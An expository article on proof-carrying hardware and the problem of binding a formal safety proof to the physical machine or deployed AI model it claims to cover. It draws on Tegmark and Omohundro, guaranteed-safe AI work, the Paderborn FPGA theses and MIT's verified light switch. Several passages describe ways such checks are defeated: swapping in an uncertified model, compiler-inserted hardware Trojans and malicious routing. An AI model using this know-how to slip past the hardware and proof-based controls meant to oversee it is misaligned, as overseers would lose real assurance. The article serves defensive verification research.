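# Proof-Carrying Hardware: Checking That a Safety Proof Belongs to the AI System in Front of You

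## How a proof can be valid and still be about another machine

A formal safety proof is a mathematical argument that a system has some stated property, written in enough detail for a computer to check every step. The specification states that property formally, for example that a program never writes outside its own memory or that a controller never opens two valves at once. The written-out proof is called a proof certificate, and a small program called a proof checker decides whether it is valid. Engineers already use such proofs for parts of processors, operating systems and aircraft controllers. In recent years, some AI researchers have argued that powerful AI systems should come with them too.

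A safety proof starts from a mathematical model of a program, a circuit or a neural network, and its conclusion holds for anything that fits the model. Whether a particular physical machine fits is an empirical question that the proof can't settle, however careful its reasoning. The difficulty of checking this is called the portability problem. Binding, the remedy where one exists, ties a certificate to one model or one device so that a substitute gets noticed.

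### The synthesizer and the chatbot

Suppose the maker of a DNA synthesizer, a machine that builds DNA molecules to order, ships it with a proof that it cannot produce anything harmful, and the proof passes the buyer's checker. The buyer still doesn't know whether the proof describes this particular machine. Its transistors and wires would have to match the ones in the proof, with no backdoor and no manufacturing defect. To check this by inspection, the buyer would need the detailed hardware and software designs, and the time and equipment to take the machine apart down to its smallest parts. Even then, it may be impossible to confirm a complete match, and a maker who gives every buyer that access also gives it to attackers.

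The problem is worse with a chatbot. Suppose a company publishes a proof that its system will not harm the people who use it over the internet. Users can't inspect the machine, and nothing in the replies shows which model produced them or where it ran. The company could run the model covered by the proof for its auditors and a cheaper one for everybody else.

Sceptics of provable safety conclude that a proof about a deployed system is worth little without continuous physical inspection, including access to the hardware, the source code, the design documents and the tools that turn source code into a running program. They doubt that the leading AI companies would agree to this, and they expect such access to create its own security problems. The two examples do show that checking the deduction doesn't establish which machine the proof describes. The case for *continuous* inspection is weaker,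 because it assumes that an inspection's results can't be relied on once the inspector leaves. That would not be true of a device that reliably detected and reported being opened. Such a device might need only one good inspection, at the factory, though whether anyone can build one is an empirical question.

### Proof-carrying code, and its extension to hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro's (2023) manifesto, *Provably safe systems*, invites this objection most directly. They argued that mathematical proof is the only means of control that still works against an adversary more intelligent than we are, because no intelligence can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. They build on proof-carrying code, an idea they credit to George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which the party that wants its program run (the producer) has to find the proof and the party that runs it (the consumer) only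 has to check it.

For example, a consumer's rule might be that no program may read outside its own memory. A producer sends a loop that adds up a list of *n* numbers, reading item *i* for every *i* from 0 to *n* − 1. The consumer's machine goes through the code and derives the claim that must hold for the program to obey the rule, which is that 0 ≤ *i* < *n* at every read. The producer's proof establishes that claim, the checker confirms each step, and the program runs. If someone alters the loop in transit so that it continues to *i* = *n*, the machine derives a claim that includes *n* < *n*, which is false, and the old proof no longer matches. The consumer does not have to trust the producer or the network, or understand the proof.

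This works because finding a proof takes far more computation than checking one. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, while Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for the MetaMath proof language that is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. They expected AI to take over the search, partly by cutting proofs into pieces. Two searches for proofs of length *n* take on the order of 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ steps, compared with 2²ⁿ for a single search for the combined proof of length 2*n*. For *n* = 20, that is about two million steps compared with about a trillion. In their scheme, an AI may write both the code and the proof, but not the checker.

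In the loop example binding came free. The consumer had every byte of the code and derived the claim from that very copy. Tegmark and Omohundro then carry the idea over to physical devices, where this no longer holds. Their "provably compliant hardware" checks that an action meets a formal specification before it carries the action out. A compliant GPU, the type of chip that runs most large AI models, would refuse code that came without a valid proof, and a compliant DNA synthesizer would not start without one. They liken such guarantees to laws of physics and call a breach "provably physically impossible". But the buyer of a chip holds an object, and a claim derived from the chip's blueprint is a claim about the blueprint. (FPGAs, chips whose circuit comes from a file loaded after manufacture, are a partial exception, since the consumer can at least check the file.)

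The same gap appears in one of the manifesto's more ambitious arguments. Gödel's completeness theorem states that whatever is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro infer from this, and from the fact that real computers have finitely many states, that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find. Even if the inference is correct, it applies only to structures that satisfy the axioms. A chip with one extra component that the axioms leave out is not such a structure, so it could misbehave even if a correct proof exists.

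### Guarantees relative to a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the programme more carefully. It defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which supplies an "auditable proof certificate" that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The paper does not require certainty, and it rates verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom. Strong guarantees, according to the paper, need at least level 8. Level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which includes a proof that the probability is zero, and level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for people to read.

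The proof guarantees safety only "relative to the world model", and Dalrymple and colleagues allow for that model to be somewhat wrong. If it errs with probability at most ε at each step, then a system proved safe over *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in a thousand and *n* is a thousand, that lower bound is about 37%. The formula is useful when someone can estimate ε. If a different machine has been substituted for the one in the model, ε could be anything up to 1, and nothing in the proof indicates its size.

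Attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware, so Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications "all the way down to the physical level". Simple sensors, memories and processors would come with physics-based proofs and a protocol guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering, and larger systems would be built from them. This is the right kind of answer, but it is only a plan. In their data centre example, "cryptographically secured hardware" is part of the world model, so the proof assumes it. A year later, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) listed verification chains "from the hardware level upward" as a research aim.

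### Designing machines that people can check

Defenders of the programme reply that nobody needs to verify arbitrary machines. No general procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop, but programmers can easily write programs that provably do, and engineers could likewise design devices to be verifiable from the start. The defenders add that useful specifications can be much narrower than "harmless". Dalrymple and colleagues speak of synthesizers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. Verifying that a machine accepts only sequences signed by a regulator would not require simulating viruses in human bodies.

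Both points are good, and they considerably weaken the complaint that such proofs are too hard to find. But they don't establish which machine the buyer actually has. The buyer of a synthesizer designed for verification still has to find out whether this unit follows the design and whether it contains the part that checks signatures. The defenders come closest to addressing this with trustworthy record-keeping, which means signed data on how a component was made, who has had it since, and how it has been maintained. Such records would help, but each is another description that somebody has to match to the physical component.

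Tegmark and Omohundro say in the body of their paper that violations will be physically impossible, but their appendix lists the hardware needed to ensure this among the open problems. They call for formal models of tamper detection, in which a device carries sensors for temperature, electric and magnetic fields, radiation, acceleration and pressure, with precise rules for when to warn the network and when to erase the device's cryptographic keys. (Erasing keys on intrusion is called zeroisation. An attacker who cannot take over the device may settle for disabling it by triggering the erasure.) They also call for "design for transparency", hardware built so that the available sensors are guaranteed to detect a certain level of physical attack. As an example of what such inspection must catch, they describe a capacitor hidden in a chip, which a rare instruction charges a little at a time until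 it opens a backdoor.

### Hashes, Merkle trees, signatures and the trusted base

Binding a proof to a file, unlike binding it to a physical object, is largely a solved problem. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash. Under the common hash function SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The hash is 32 bytes long whether the input is one word or the weights of a large model (the numbers, set during training, that determine the model's behaviour). A certificate that contains the hash of a model file therefore applies only to that file.

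Hashing a very large file means reading all of it. A Merkle tree lets someone check one piece at a time. Suppose a file is cut into four blocks with hashes h₁ to h₄. Hashing h₁ and h₂ together gives h₁₂, hashing h₃ and h₄ together gives h₃₄, and hashing those two results together gives the root. Anyone who knows the root can check the third block alone if they are given h₄ and h₁₂. They hash the block, hash the result together with h₄, hash h₁₂ together with that, and compare the outcome with the root. For a file of about a million blocks, they would need twenty supplied hashes, or 640 bytes.

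A digital signature ties a statement to the holder of a key. The signer signs with a private key and publishes a matching public key for checking. In a small example of the older RSA scheme, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign a document whose hash is 4, the signer computes 4⁷, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. A reader cubes 16, divides by 33 and gets remainder 4, which matches the hash. If anyone had altered the document so that its hash became 5, the two would not have matched. Forging a signature means finding the 7, which is easy after factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody knows how to factor.

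Put these together and a laboratory can publish a signed certificate: the model with this hash has this property. The signature shows that the holder of the laboratory's key issued the certificate and that nobody has altered it since. It shows nothing about what is running. The certificate is itself a file, and a dishonest operator can copy it, display it next to a different model and invite everyone to check the signature, which will pass. Adding the hash helps only a user who can hash what the machine has actually loaded, and the user of a remote service has no way to do that. The operator could of course report the right hash, but then the user is back to taking the operator's word. What is missing is a statement from the device itself, signed with a key that the operator cannot extract. That is the idea of attestation, and it in turn needs a key certificate, a manufacturer's signed statement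 that the key belongs to a genuine device. (Despite the name, a key certificate proves no property of any program.)

The trusted base is everything that has to work without being checked, and it is never empty. In the loop example, it contains the proof checker, the computer that runs the checker, the code that derives the claim, and the description of what each processor instruction does. The method's main attraction is that neither the producer nor the AI that found the proof has to be trusted. With the chatbot, the trusted base is in effect the whole company. A 300-line checker is small, but it runs on a processor with billions of transistors, and a fault in the wrong one could make the checker accept an invalid proof.

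### What a certificate for an AI system can cover

At present, such certificates are narrow. Existing tools can prove simple properties of modest neural networks over a bounded region of inputs, such as that an output never falls below some threshold. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) tried this on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, using a method that passes a whole box of inputs through the layers at once and tracks the lowest and highest values each unit can take. The method certified boxes covering up to 49% of the intended safe region and was inconclusive for boxes covering 64% or more. For chatbots, which take open-ended text, the available evidence is statistical, such as test scores and red-teaming results.

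Agarwal, an independent researcher, argues in a preprint that this situation is permanent, because no procedure can certify alignment over an unbounded range of inputs while being sound (it never passes a bad system), complete (it never rejects a good one) and fast. Part of the argument rests on the established result that verifying a common type of network is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. The other part, which is less secure, is that a fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs, and a good and a bad system may agree on all of them. Agarwal gives the example of a classifier that outputs 1 when its input exceeds a number θ and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. If every query misses the interval between 0.04 and 0.06, the results cannot distinguish a θ of 0.04 from one of 0.06. But a verifier with the model file can read θ directly, and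 the box method also works from the weights. The argument therefore supports a limit on general procedures for arbitrary networks, but it does not rule out verifying systems built to be verifiable. Tegmark and Omohundro expected that most of their proof-carrying programs would not be neural networks.

A proof is also limited by its specification. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that any specification of an ambiguous outside concept such as "harm" will always be incomplete, and proposes physically enforced limits that do not depend on the state of the software. If Young is right, safety depends more on the hardware, where binding a proof to the system is hardest.

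### Six links between a proof and a running system

Even a narrow certificate is useful only if, as Agarwal also notes, the verified network represents the deployed one. For example, a small network might set the rate of a hospital infusion pump, with a proof that the rate never exceeds a safe maximum for any sensor reading in a given range. The patient benefits from this proof only if six things are all true.

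1. The proof is valid for the intended property. The checker can confirm the deduction, but only people can judge whether the specification captures what they care about. A cap on the hourly rate does not limit the total dose over a day.

2. The proof concerns this model file. If the maker retrained the network last month, the old certificate is still valid and is about the old weights. A hash in the certificate exposes the mismatch.

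3. The arithmetic that the machine executes is the arithmetic in the proof. Many proofs treat numbers as exact, while computers round. In standard double-precision arithmetic (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give results that differ in the last digit, so the order in which a chip adds things up can change a network's output, and near a threshold a tiny change can matter.

4. This file is what this device runs. The right file may sit in the pump's storage while the start-up software loads another one. Attestation addresses this link.

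5. The chip matches its design. Someone at the design house or the factory may have added a circuit that misbehaves under chosen conditions, a hardware Trojan. The file is then correct, the device truthfully reports having loaded it, and the pump still delivers the wrong dose.

6. This copy of the chip works, and nobody tampers with it later. Two chips from the same faultless design can differ because one has a defect that makes it multiply certain numbers wrongly without raising an error. A sound chip can also fall into the wrong hands after delivery, which is the reason for enclosures that respond to being opened.

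One broken link is enough to undo the guarantee. The links also need different kinds of evidence. Anyone with the files can study the property, the model file and the arithmetic anywhere. What a device has loaded, how its chip was made and what has happened to it since are facts about one object in one place. The hospital can at least lock the pump in a cupboard or send it to a laboratory. The chatbot's user can do neither, and depends on messages sent over the network for all six links.

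## Circuits that ship with their proofs

The buyer of an FPGA receives much of the hardware as a file. An FPGA contains a grid of small lookup tables and one-bit memories, connected by wires and programmable switches. A lookup table with six inputs stores 64 bits, one for each combination of inputs, so it can replace any small group of logic gates. The configuration file, or bitstream, fills in the tables and sets the switches. Most FPGAs lose these settings when the power goes off and reload the file at the next start, which gives the owner a chance to check it.

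In 2009, Drzevitzky, Kastens and Platzner, computer scientists at Paderborn in Germany, proposed proof-carrying hardware, in which the file carries a proof, as in proof-carrying code. Drzevitzky's 2012 thesis, *Proof-Carrying Hardware*, describes embedded devices that download new circuits from untrusted suppliers and lack the computing power to verify them. Wiersema (2021), in *Guaranteeing Properties of Reconfigurable Hardware Circuits with Proof-Carrying Hardware*, a later thesis from the same group, identifies dangers besides the supplier. Designers build circuits largely from other firms' modules and compile them with the FPGA manufacturer's software, and an attacker may alter the bitstream in storage or in transit. Encryption and authentication do not entirely remove this last danger, since researchers have found ways around both.

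### Checking a circuit against its specification

The consumer first writes a specification of what the circuit should do and a safety policy that it must satisfy. The first prototype used a very strict policy, which required the delivered circuit to produce the same outputs as the specification for every input. The producer designs the circuit, compiles it into a bitstream, and then recovers the circuit from that file so that the proof applies to what the consumer receives. The producer then proves that the recovered circuit satisfies the policy and sends the consumer the bitstream and the proof.

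The consumer recovers the circuit from the received file in the same way and derives the claim again from that circuit and the original specification. The consumer then checks that the proof starts from this claim and that every step is correct. If both checks pass, the consumer loads the bitstream, and otherwise rejects it.

To state the claim, both sides build a circuit called a miter. It feeds the same inputs to the specification and the implementation, then compares each pair of corresponding outputs with an XOR gate, which gives 1 when its two inputs differ. An OR gate combines the results, so the miter outputs 1 exactly when at least one pair differs. The two circuits are equivalent if no input makes the miter output 1.

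Drzevitzky's example is a half adder, which adds two bits X and Y and returns a sum bit and a carry bit. One version computes the sum with a single XOR gate. Another uses two AND gates to compute "X but not Y" and "Y but not X", and an OR gate to combine the results. The two versions agree on all four combinations of X and Y, so the miter always gives 0. If someone replaces the XOR gate with an OR gate, the circuit still handles 0 + 0, 0 + 1 and 1 + 0 correctly, but for 1 + 1 its sum bit is 1 instead of 0, and the miter gives 1.

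Trying every input works for two bits, but there are 2²⁵⁶ ways to choose two 128-bit numbers to multiply. The producer therefore turns the miter into a logical formula and runs a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. If there are none, some solvers can write out the reason as a resolution proof, in which each step combines earlier conditions into a new one until a contradiction appears. A small case, adapted from Drzevitzky, has four conditions:

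- *a* is true
- *a* is false or *c* is true
- *c* is false or *b* is true
- at least one of *a*, *b* and *c* is false

The first two give *c*, and *c* with the third gives *b*. All three are then true, which contradicts the fourth.

As in the loop example, the consumer derives the claim from the delivered copy, in this case by rebuilding the miter. Binding the proof to the file therefore requires no hash or signature.

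### Circuits with memory

A half adder has no memory, but most useful circuits do. Their outputs depend on stored bits, called the circuit's state, which can change at every clock tick. Drzevitzky handled such circuits by unrolling them. She copied the circuit once per tick, connected the stored bits of each copy to the next, and treated the chain as one large circuit without memory. Her prototype covered 1,000 ticks, which is the first hundred-thousandth of a second on a chip running at 100 MHz. A malicious circuit that began misbehaving after that would still pass the check.

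*Proof-Carrying Hardware via IC3* (Isenberg and Wehrheim, 2014) removed this limit. IC3, an algorithm by Aaron Bradley, proves safety properties of circuits for runs of any length. While doing so, it computes a formula, which Isenberg and Wehrheim shipped as the proof. The consumer also no longer needs a complete specification, because the method works for any property of the form "this bad state never occurs".

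The proof works by induction. It shows that the property holds at the start and that no single step can break it. A property can be true and still fail the second condition. For example, a machine might have four states, numbered 0 to 3. It starts in state 0 and moves from 0 to 1, from 1 to 0, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 3. The consumer's property is that the machine never enters state 3, which is true because it alternates between 0 and 1 forever. But the property alone doesn't rule out state 2, even though the machine can never reach that state. If we assume only that the machine is not in state 3, it could be in state 2, and the next step would break the property.

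The remedy is an inductive strengthening, a narrower condition *F* that every step preserves. Here *F* is the set {0, 1}. For a real circuit, *F* is a logical formula about the stored bits. If our machine stores its state as a two-digit binary number, *F* is the condition that the first digit is 0. The formula *I* describes the starting states, *T* describes the possible steps, *P* is the property, and *F*′ is *F* applied to the state after a step. The consumer makes three checks.

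1. Initiation: *I* ∧ ¬*F* has no solution, so every starting state lies in *F*. In the example, 0 does.
2. Consecution: *F* ∧ *T* ∧ ¬*F*′ has no solution, so no step leads out of *F*. In the example, 0 leads to 1 and 1 leads to 0.
3. Strengthening: *F* ∧ ¬*P* has no solution, so no state in *F* violates the property. In the example, 3 is not in *F*.

The machine therefore starts inside *F* and can never leave it, so it never reaches state 3. The consumer checks only single steps, but the conclusion holds for runs of any length.

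Suppose an attacker changes the step from 1 to 0 into a step from 1 to 2. The machine would then go from 0 through 1 and 2 to 3. The consumer derives *T* from the altered file, finds a step from 1 (inside *F*) to 2 (outside *F*), and rejects the file. The attacker cannot repair the proof by adding 2 to *F*, because 2 leads to 3. Adding 3 as well would satisfy consecution but fail the strengthening check.

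The producer's work is to find *F*. IC3 looks for states like 2, which satisfy the property but can lead to a violation. It shows that the circuit cannot reach them and adds conditions that exclude them. A circuit with *n* stored bits has up to 2ⁿ states, so the search can take a very long time.

### What proving and checking cost

Isenberg and Wehrheim measured both sides on circuits that multiply two numbers over many clock cycles, using a miter to compare each circuit with its specification.

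| Multiplier | Finding the proof | Checking the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.28 s | 0.01 s |
| 32-bit | 55.18 s | 0.04 s |
| 64-bit | 664.6 s | 0.11 s |
| 128-bit | 73,910 s | 0.17 s |

For the largest multiplier, the producer needed more than twenty hours and the consumer about a sixth of a second, a ratio of more than 400,000 to one. The proofs took up less than 1.5 KB, compared with up to 700 MB for the earlier method of unrolling and resolution.

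Multipliers are a favorable case for the method, though. On five circuits from a 2013 verification competition, proving took from under 3 to almost 700 times as long as checking, and the slowest check took 22.5 seconds. The second check is the bottleneck, because it involves the formula for every possible step of the circuit. Isenberg and Wehrheim suggest that the producer could also send a proof that this formula has no solution. The consumer would then not have to search for one, but the file would be larger.

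Wiersema reports a later comparison in which the unrolled version covered only 100 ticks. For one large competition circuit, the producer spent 57 minutes finding an inductive strengthening, which the consumer then verified in 1.4 seconds. With unrolling, the producer needed about a minute and the consumer 51 seconds. The consumer's peak memory use was about 6,500 MiB with unrolling and 363 MiB without it. The unbounded proof took the producer far longer, which is acceptable here because the consumer is the one short of time and computing power.

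### What "tamper-proof" covers

Isenberg and Wehrheim call their scheme tamper-proof, assuming the consumer can trust the checker and the program that builds the miter. An attacker who alters the proof either makes it invalid, and the consumer rejects it, or happens to produce another valid *F*, which works just as well. An attacker who alters the circuit may change the number of inputs or outputs, so that the consumer cannot build the miter, or may make *F* invalid. If *F* is still valid, the altered circuit also has the property.

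The four-state machine shows why this last case is not a loophole. Suppose the attacker changes the step from state 2 to lead to 0 instead of 3. *F* = {0, 1} still passes all three checks. The machine still never enters state 3, which is all the consumer asked for, so it doesn't matter who made the file or whether it was changed on the way.

The check can also reject a harmless file. If the attacker redirects 1 to 2 and 2 to 0, the machine cycles through 0, 1 and 2 and stays safe, but the old *F* fails at the step from 1 to 2. Such errors deprive the consumer of a working circuit but don't compromise safety.

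Drzevitzky makes the stronger claim that any accidental damage or malicious change to the bitstream or the proof would make the check fail. This is closer to true for her resolution proofs, which start from the exact conditions of one miter, than for an inductive strengthening, which can fit many circuits. She also argues that an attacker who passes off an outdated bitstream gains nothing if it still satisfies the current policy, because the old version already had the required property. That is right about the properties the policy covers, but the attacker could still bring back a flaw outside the policy that the update had fixed.

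A bad policy can let through much worse. If the step from state 0 is changed to lead back to 0, the machine never moves again, yet it still satisfies "never 3" and the proof remains valid. This would be a nuisance in a video filter, but it could be a disaster in a circuit that has to open a relief valve. Requiring full equivalence with a specification closes this gap only if the specification is complete and correct, and such a specification is hard to write for a large circuit.

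Equivalent circuits can differ in how long they take, and a specification may itself permit a leak. Wiersema therefore extended the method to some of these properties, including limits on completion time. To show that a secret does not influence a public output, he builds a miter from two copies of the same circuit, gives both the same public inputs but different secrets, and proves that their public outputs never differ. Drzevitzky acknowledges that the scheme does not cover physical attacks, such as reading secrets from a chip's power consumption.

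The argument also assumes that the file the consumer checked is the one loaded onto the chip. Someone with access to the board may be able to load a different one afterwards.

### On real FPGAs, a larger trusted base

All this depends on recovering the circuit from the bitstream, but manufacturers keep their bitstream formats secret. Drzevitzky worked with an FPGA that existed only on paper. Others have reverse-engineered the formats of several commercial chips, but Wiersema decided against basing proofs on that work because the reconstruction might contain mistakes and the manufacturer could change the format at any time.

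He instead used a virtual FPGA, a circuit that runs on a commercial FPGA and behaves like a small FPGA, with its own lookup tables, switches and a bitstream whose format is public. The owner first loads the virtual FPGA with the manufacturer's tools and then loads the proof-carrying circuit into it. By published estimates, the circuit takes up 40 to 100 times as much chip area this way as it would if it ran directly on the commercial FPGA.

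Wiersema's first demonstrator, on a Xilinx board, processed webcam images. The consumer described a filter, such as one that mirrors the picture and swaps its colours, in the circuit-design language Verilog. The producer compiled it for the virtual FPGA and proved it equivalent to the description. Replacing a filter took 0.16 seconds, compared with about a minute for reloading the whole chip. But the proofs saved the consumer hardly any work. For the mirror filter, the producer needed 0.129 seconds and the consumer 0.121, because both spent most of their time building the miter. Wiersema concedes that circuits this small could show that the method runs on real hardware but not that it is worthwhile.

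The second demonstrator, which the group showed at a conference exhibition in 2019, used inductive strengthenings. The producer proved that a "guard dog" circuit blocked forbidden data, rather than proving something about the entire video system. One rule was that the red value of a pixel must not exceed half its maximum. A monitor circuit flagged pixels that broke a rule, and an enforcement circuit turned them black. The miter sent arbitrary pixels through both circuits and then into a second monitor, and the proof showed that the second monitor never raised an alarm.

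A guard circuit can protect a system even if someone later adds unverified modules, but only if every path runs through it. To help ensure this, Wiersema describes leaving empty strips between modules and allowing only a few known connections, which the consumer can trace in the bitstream. He admits that a dishonest producer could hide the real circuit inside one module and include the others only for show, so the consumer would also need proofs about what each module does and where its data flows.

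In one run of this demonstrator, the consumer's side took 3.3 seconds. Almost all of that time went into establishing what the proof had to be about, with 2.1 seconds spent recovering the circuit from the bitstream and 1.1 seconds building the miter. Checking the inductive strengthening took less than 0.06 seconds.

The consumer's trusted base includes the programs that read the bitstream and build the miter and, in the second demonstrator, the program that translates written rules into monitor circuits. The three checks on *F* require a SAT solver, which is far more complicated than a program that only retraces a proof. Wiersema's group added a way to export those checks so that the producer can send a resolution proof for them too. At least one checker for such proofs, gratchk, has been formally verified. The proof does not cover the underlying virtual FPGA, the manufacturer's tools that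 compiled it or the physical chip.

### Proofs about source code, and the attacks they miss

*Proof-Carrying Hardware Intellectual Property* (Love, Jin and Makris, 2012) takes another approach. Its name refers to the trade in ready-made circuit designs. The producer delivers a design's source code, written in a subset of Verilog, with a proof in Coq, a program that helps people write proofs and checks every step. The consumer checks the proof and then compiles the design. Drzevitzky regards this approach as one instance of her own earlier concept.

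Working at this level avoids the secret bitstream formats, and people can guide the proof where an automatic search would run out of time. But that guidance takes human work, and the seller has to hand over the source code, which many firms regard as a trade secret. Isenberg and Wehrheim point out that the 2012 work includes no evaluation, so nobody can compare its overhead with that of their method.

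The more serious weakness is in the binding between proof and chip. The proof is about the source code, but the chip receives a bitstream, which the manufacturer's compiler produces from that code. If the compiler adds something, the proof remains valid but no longer describes the circuit on the chip. Wiersema notes that Krieg, Wolf and Jantsch described such an attack on FPGA design tools, which inserts a hardware Trojan after the source code has passed verification.

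Jin later proposed testing the compiler by comparing how secret data flows through a design before and after compilation. A clean result on one design would be a reason to trust the compiler if a malicious compiler tampered with every design it handled. But an attacker could write one that tampers only with a particular target, and testing it on other designs would not reveal the tampering.

Checking the bitstream should catch such an insertion, since the Trojan is already in the file when the consumer recovers the circuit. The Paderborn group tested this in 2019 against a Trojan hidden in a malicious lookup table, and Wiersema reports that proof-carrying hardware detected it. Two years later, Ahmed, Wiersema and Platzner published their own attack in *Malicious Routing: Circumventing Bitstream-level Verification for FPGAs*. Routing is the network of wires and switches that connects the lookup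 tables.

If the recovered circuit is the one the chip implements, a valid inductive strengthening proves that the circuit has the property in question. An attack can therefore get around the check only by exploiting a fault in the tools, a property missing from the policy, or a difference between the circuit the consumer recovers and the one that runs. Wiersema's assurance that the consumer will detect every manipulation that affects the safety policy holds only if the tools are sound and the two circuits are the same.

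The chip itself is harder to assess. Wiersema follows Trimberger's argument that a factory is a poor place to attack an FPGA's programmable part, because the final circuit isn't there yet. A saboteur wouldn't know which buyer would get which chip or where the sensitive signals would run, and would have to alter every chip, which would raise the risk of discovery. The argument is plausible for attacks on a particular circuit but weaker for crude attacks, such as a switch that disables the chip. It also doesn't cover the fixed components in modern FPGAs, such as built-in processors, and Wiersema notes that attacks on fixed components have already occurred. Altering a fixed component wouldn't change the bitstream or its proof, so the consumer's check would still pass.

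## One proof for a whole device, from program to processor

A circuit that passes such a check can still run a faulty program. Most devices depend on an application, drivers that operate the peripherals, a compiler that turns both into machine code, and a processor that executes the code. Engineers have verified examples of each, but bugs also arise when the people who build different layers make slightly different assumptions about how those layers interact.

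An example comes from RISC-V, an open instruction set (a standard that defines what each machine instruction does). On a 32-bit RISC-V processor, a shift instruction uses only the lowest five bits of the shift distance, so shifting a number left by 32 places leaves it unchanged. A compiler writer might expect the result to be 0, because every bit has moved out of the register. The compiler and the processor could then each have a valid proof, based on different readings of the same instruction, and the device would still compute the wrong answer.

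Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues at MIT ruled out such mismatches in a network-controlled light switch (*Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, 2021). They represented its application, drivers, compiler and RISC-V processor in Coq as one mathematical object and proved that the whole meets its specification. They wrote that earlier projects of this kind had invented simplified instruction sets or used unrealistic input and output. MIT CSAIL's *High-Assurance Software* page describes the result as a single theorem about "everything digital" in the system.

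### The theorem about the light switch

The group's public code repository, *bedrock2*, includes a picture of the device. An FPGA implements the processor and is wired to an Ethernet card, which receives the commands, and to a relay, which switches the bulb.

The theorem is about the processor's inputs and outputs. A program operates a peripheral by reading and writing certain memory addresses. The trace is the record of these operations, and the specification defines which traces are acceptable. For a light switch, an acceptable trace might begin with the operations that start the Ethernet card. The processor would then repeatedly find no packet, discard an invalid one, or receive a valid command and set the relay to match. A trace in which the relay switches on without a command would be unacceptable. According to the theorem, the trace is acceptable at every moment, whatever arrives from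 the network.

The proof works by induction, like the IC3 proofs for circuits, but people wrote the condition that every step must preserve, whereas IC3 searches for it automatically. The device's program runs a setup routine and then repeats a loop forever. Its state is hard to describe halfway through the loop, so the condition is that the machine is a finite number of steps away from a state that can occur at the end of an iteration.

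Like the policy "never 3" for the four-state machine, the theorem allows a device that does nothing. If the processor froze, its trace would stop but still be acceptable.

### How the proofs join

The application and drivers are written in Bedrock2, a small language resembling C. The first proof shows that every possible run of the source program produces an acceptable trace, because nobody knows in advance what the network will deliver. Bedrock2 omits some features to make this proof easier. For example, functions cannot call themselves, because the group always wants to prove that a program won't run out of stack space.

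The compiler translates the program in several phases. Given `x = (a + b) - c`, it first splits the expression into `t = a + b` and `x = t - c`. It then assigns the variables to registers, moves any left over to memory, selects instructions and encodes them as bytes. If `t` is in register 5 and `a` and `b` are in registers 6 and 7, the addition becomes the 32-bit word 007302b3 in hexadecimal. The compiler's theorem is that if every run of the source program satisfies some condition on memory and the trace, so does every run of the machine code from a suitable starting state.

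The processor comes from Kami, a Coq framework for designing and verifying hardware. The processor has a four-stage pipeline, so it works on several instructions at once, while the RISC-V specification executes them one at a time. If an instruction needs a result that the previous one hasn't finished computing, the processor must wait for it or pass it across early. The proof shows that such overlaps never produce a trace that the specification forbids. Kami also has its own description of RISC-V, written from the hardware designer's point of view, so a further proof connects that description to the one the compiler uses.

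In simplified form, let *H* be the set of traces that the processor design can produce when it runs the compiled bytes. Let *M* be the set that the RISC-V specification allows for those bytes, *S* the set that the source program allows, and *A* the set of acceptable traces. The three proofs show that *H* ⊆ *M*, *M* ⊆ *S* and *S* ⊆ *A*, so *H* ⊆ *A*.

The final statement no longer mentions *M* or *S*. If the group had copied the shift instruction wrongly from the RISC-V manual, either a proof would have failed, or the compiler and the processor would have used the same wrong definition and the light switch would still have worked. So a reader doesn't have to trust the definitions of the programming language or the instruction set, as long as both sides of each interface use the same definition.

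### The garage-door opener

The group's second device does more, but its proof covers less of the hardware. In *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server*, Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2024) verified a garage-door opener, a small server that flips one bit of state when it receives a properly authenticated message. Their theorem relates the installed machine code to the network packets that enter and leave the device, and to a mathematical definition of the elliptic-curve cryptography that authenticates them. That definition uses whole numbers hundreds of bits long. A 32-bit processor has to split a 256-bit number into eight pieces, and losing a carry between two pieces would give a wrong answer. The proof rules out such errors and shows that memory use stays within a fixed limit.

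The theorem covers all the software on the device. Erbsen and colleagues verified some libraries as mathematical functions and others as C-like programs or machine code, then combined the results in Coq. The only verification tool a reader still has to trust is Coq's kernel, the part that checks proofs. Erbsen's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Foundational Integration Verification of Diverse Software and Hardware Components*, describes a proof that the machine code of such a server will "always eventually satisfy a trace predicate", a property that a permanently frozen server could violate.

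But this theorem stops at machine code. It assumes that the microcontroller that ran the server follows the specification of its instructions.

| Layer | Light switch | Garage-door opener |
|---|---|---|
| Application and drivers | proved | proved |
| Compiler | proved | proved |
| Instruction set | internal to the proof | assumed |
| Processor design | proved | assumed |
| Translation of the design into a circuit | assumed | assumed |
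| Physical chip and peripherals | assumed | assumed |

A mistake in the description of the instruction set could therefore make the theorem false for the real garage-door opener, but not for the light switch.

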